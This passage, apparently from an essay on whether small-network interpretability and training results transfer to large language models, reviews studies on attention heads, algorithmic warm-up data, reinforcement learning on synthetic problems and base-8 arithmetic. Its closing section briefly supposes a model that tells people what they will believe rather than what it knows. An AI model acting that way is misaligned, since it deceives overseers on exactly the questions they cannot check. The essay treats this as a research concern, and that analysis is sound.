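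Safety research has the additional difficulty that a network trained only on arithmetic has no understanding of what its developers want, while a capable model's understanding of this is part of the alignment problem. If a training method makes the small network follow the intended rule, that is very weak evidence that the method would work on a capable model.

### When two models share a mechanism

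To verify a mechanism on another model, researchers have to decide what would count as finding the same one. It can't just be "the third head in layer 4", because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which parts of two models might correspond:

- function: they do the same job;
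- position: they are at a similar depth in the network;
- development: they appear at a similar point in training;
- relations: they interact with other parts in the same way;
- configuration: their weights or activity have a similar geometry.

Function is the minimum, and a match on the others makes it more convincing that the mechanism is the same.

Trott tested position and development on a simple kind of attention head, which attends to the token immediately before the current one. The test used Pythia, a family of open models all trained on the same text, in four sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine seeds for each size.

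The heads formed at similar times in all four model sizes, usually after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in how strongly each model's best head attended to the previous token. The heads' location was much less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest head was sometimes in one layer and sometimes in the next. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and the heads came to attend more strongly to the previous token.

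This was a favourable case, as Trott acknowledges, because the models shared their design and training data and the heads were very simple. The test also measured only where the heads attended, not whether the models used the result. A small network trained on sums and a language model trained on web text have much less in common, so there is less reason to expect their mechanisms to match.

### Algorithmic data as a warm-up for ordinary text

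Jiang and colleagues trained models briefly on the output of simple algorithms before giving them ordinary pre-training. One algorithm merged two lists and dropped any repeats, another removed repeats from a single list, and a third sorted a list. Models with this early training needed less ordinary data to reach the same loss as models without it, which suggests that they had learned more than tricks for handling lists. The table gives the results for small models, which had 124 million weights in the web text and code experiments.

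| Ordinary training data | Algorithmic tokens first | Share of the ordinary data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 2.1 million | 55% |
| Computer code | 2.1 million | 67% |
| Mathematics problems | 10.4 million | 86% |

Even the largest of these warm-ups was under 1% of the ordinary data.

The benefit persisted in models with 1.3 billion weights, which needed 66% of the web text and 75% of the code. The savings were smaller than in the small models, and the warm-up was longer, at 82 million tokens. But the amount of ordinary data also changed, so the comparison doesn't show that the benefit shrinks as models grow. When the large models trained on all the ordinary data, the warm-up raised accuracy on a grammar test from 73.2% to 75.5%, but raised scores on two tests of common sense by less than one percentage point.

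Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the benefit of early training had a trivial cause. Shuffling the training sequences removed the benefit. To test whether early training had merely given the weights a convenient size, they shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement. Accuracy fell to that of a network with no early training on every task except sorting, where part of the benefit remained.

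Learning to focus attention on a few tokens does not seem to explain the benefit of early training either. The researchers forced three attention heads in a network without early training to focus as narrowly as the useful heads in a network with it, but the network without early training still did much worse at retrieving items from a list. They ran these controls on small networks and algorithmic tasks, so trivial causes are harder to exclude for the gains on text and code.

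Early training could also make networks worse at a later task. Small networks first trained on a simulated stack, where items are added to and removed from the top of a pile, scored 21% on sorting, compared with 83% for networks with no early training. Learning one algorithm may therefore help with some tasks and hinder others.

These results are good evidence that networks can reuse some of what they learn from abstract sequences when they process text. They don't show that a small network's mistakes will reappear in a large one, because Jiang and colleagues tested whether trained weights were a good starting point, not whether two models behave alike.

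### Reinforcement learning on fictional families

Kabra and colleagues took models already trained on ordinary text, trained them further with reinforcement learning on generated problems, and then tested them on real questions that require combining facts from several passages. The main experiments used four models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights. Each trained on 10,000 problems from one of four generators, which produced questions about fictional people, arithmetic story problems, family-tree problems, and puzzles about liars and truth-tellers.

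None of these problems contained facts that could help with the real questions, but scores still rose on all five real test sets. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, improved by 56% to 131% after training on the problems about fictional people. Although the reward depended only on the final answer, the models' written reasoning also included more of the correct intermediate answers after training, so the models probably got better at following the steps.

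A model might also score higher because it has learned to use the required answer format. To measure this effect, the researchers trained copies of the models with a reward for the format alone. The table compares this format training with two ways of training on arithmetic stories. The scores measure overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1, on HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia.

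| Model | Before training | Format reward only | Imitating worked solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Kabra and colleagues conclude that all of the Qwen3 models' improvement came from learning to combine knowledge. That is plausible for the smaller model but too strong for the larger one, where the format reward alone produced more than half of the gain on this test. Each score has a standard error of about 0.02, so the exact share is uncertain. Format mattered a great deal for a third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, whose score rose from 0.02 to 0.43 with the format reward.

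Results were less consistent in two models of 4 and 7 billion weights. These models were already good at the real questions, so they had less to gain. They also made fewer attempts at each practice problem because memory was limited, and each was trained with only one seed. So it isn't clear whether the benefit shrinks as models grow or these two had worse training.

### An effect of size that small networks didn't show

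Other experiments found differences between small networks and language models. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, studied how models extend a category to a new case. Suppose "dax" names a red circle and a red square, and "wug" names a blue square. Colour alone explains all three labels, so someone looking for a rule will call a blue circle a wug. Someone who compares the blue circle with each example will be undecided, because it shares its shape with one dax and its colour with the wug.

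The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on numerical versions of this puzzle. The networks followed the rule when they learned the labels during training, but when they got the labelled examples only in the prompt, they chose each of the two labels about equally often, as if comparing examples.

Unlike the small transformers, a language model with 70 billion weights, given examples in words, followed the rule more often than comparison would predict, though not always. This tendency was weaker in a model with 7 billion weights, and a model with 1 billion behaved much like the small transformers. But Chan and colleagues saw no such trend when they enlarged the small transformers by adding layers or attention heads.

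They suggest that their transformers may still have been too small, or that size matters only with certain kinds of data. The second explanation has some support. When they trained a small transformer on prompts that required it to find the rule, it learned to apply rules in new prompts too. So the network was capable of this behaviour, but its earlier training hadn't encouraged it. Someone who studied only the original networks at different sizes would have wrongly concluded that size has no effect on this tendency.

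### Trying to rebuild a language model's behaviour

Ye, Jia and Ren began with large language models. They gave the models a few sums with answers that were one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, and then asked for 3 + 3. All six models learned to add one at least some of the time, and two were almost perfect after eight examples.

In Gemma-2, a model with 9 billion weights, the researchers traced this to three groups of attention heads. One group seems to detect when the answer in an example differs from the expected one. A second carries this difference to the new sum, and a third helps determine the final output. When the researchers replaced the output of six heads in the second group with what those heads produce for ordinary sums, accuracy on the altered sums fell from 86% to zero, and the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Replacing six random heads made little difference.

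They found similar groups in three other language models, with some variations. The same six heads in Gemma-2 also helped it shift letters along the alphabet. This is the kind of evidence needed to support the third claim, though it comes from comparing large models with each other.

Ye, Jia and Ren then tried to produce the behaviour in three-layer transformers trained from scratch. Each prompt had five example sums, which showed how much to add to the ordinary answer. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

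| Training prompts | Tested on ordinary sums | Tested on sums plus one | Tested on sums plus two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sums only | 98% | 1% | 0% |
| Half ordinary, half plus one | 54% | 42% | 2% |
| Half ordinary, half plus two | 16% | 76% | 11% |

The second row is roughly what we would expect from a network that adds correctly but ignores the examples and guesses whether to add one. The third row is stranger because the network usually added one, even though that was never correct in training. The researchers suggest that it averaged the two tasks. The three scores in that row add up to about 100%, as they would if the network gave the same mixture of answers regardless of the examples.

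More layers and different mixtures of the two tasks didn't help, but this preliminary study tried only a few kinds of training data. Todd and colleagues' small transformers did learn to work out what symbols meant from the prompt, after training on sequences in which the meanings kept changing. Perhaps two kinds of sum wasn't enough variety for the networks to learn a general way of using examples. In this study, knowing how a large model does something was not enough to make a small one learn to do it.

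### Why a small model's failure sets no ceiling

When a small network fails, we learn that one design, trained on one dataset, didn't solve a task under certain conditions. A larger model may differ in several ways that matter, and some of the clearest evidence for this comes from small models.

One difference between large language models and the small models in these experiments is the variety of their training data. Ramesh and colleagues' models failed on most chains of functions, but solved them after just ten chains were added to the training data, and a large model's pre-training includes a huge range of combinations. Zhao and colleagues tested larger pretrained models on DataAlchemy, but only after long, narrow fine-tuning, so their tests don't capture this advantage well.

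Size and written reasoning also affect how well a model does. Extra layers helped with the puzzles about Alice, and a written tally helped with parity. Tools can remove some difficulties altogether. For example, a model that can run a program doesn't need to add 50-digit numbers itself.

A model may score zero on a task because of its training rather than its size. A code model with 124 million weights solved none of a set of programming problems in up to 80 attempts each. An otherwise identical model that Jiang and colleagues had first trained on algorithmic data solved some of them.

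Large models have also solved hard mathematical problems that were new to them. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, writing their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. It would therefore have been wrong to infer from small models that language models can't reason correctly beyond familiar problems. Even if the large models only recombined patterns from their training data, doing so produced correct proofs for new Olympiad problems, so that description tells us little about what models will be unable to do.

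### Why success on hard problems doesn't identify the rule

Such proofs also don't show that large models have learned the rules their developers intended. Two different rules can give the same answer even to an extremely hard problem. The bracket models followed different rules but did almost equally well on ordinary strings. Longer or harder ordinary strings would not have revealed the difference if the rules still agreed on them.

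Ye, Jia and Ren found an example in the language model Gemma-2. They gave it sums in base 8, which has no digits 8 or 9, so 7 + 1 is written 10. Each prompt included 32 worked examples before the sum. They then grouped the sums by how the correct answer differs from the ordinary decimal one.

| Change needed to the decimal answer | Example in base 8 | Decimal answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 + 16 = 76 | 76 | 93% |
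| Both digits | 13 + 35 = 50 | 48 | 16% |
| Last digit only | 25 + 16 = 43 | 41 | 14% |

The model mostly gave the decimal answer and occasionally adjusted it. If the last digits of the two numbers are random, the decimal answer is also correct in base 8 for 56% of sums. These accuracies would then give an overall score of about 59%, with nearly nine in ten of the correct answers on those sums. An overall score can hide the rule a model is using, and a reader who saw only the 59% might conclude that this model had partly learned base 8. Gemma-2 dates from 2024 and had to answer immediately, so the result doesn't show how well current models do arithmetic.

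Success across many hard problems is still some evidence about which rule a model has learned. A crude shortcut such as "always give the decimal answer" would not produce long, correct proofs, so a model that writes them must be doing something better. This eliminates many bad rules, but not those that also lead to correct proofs.

The rules that remain can be the ones that matter for safety. Christiano's honesty problem contrasts a model that says what it knows with one that says what people will believe. When a computer checks every step of a proof, both models have to write a correct proof. They would differ only on questions where nobody can check the answer, and proving more theorems doesn't show what a model would do on those questions.
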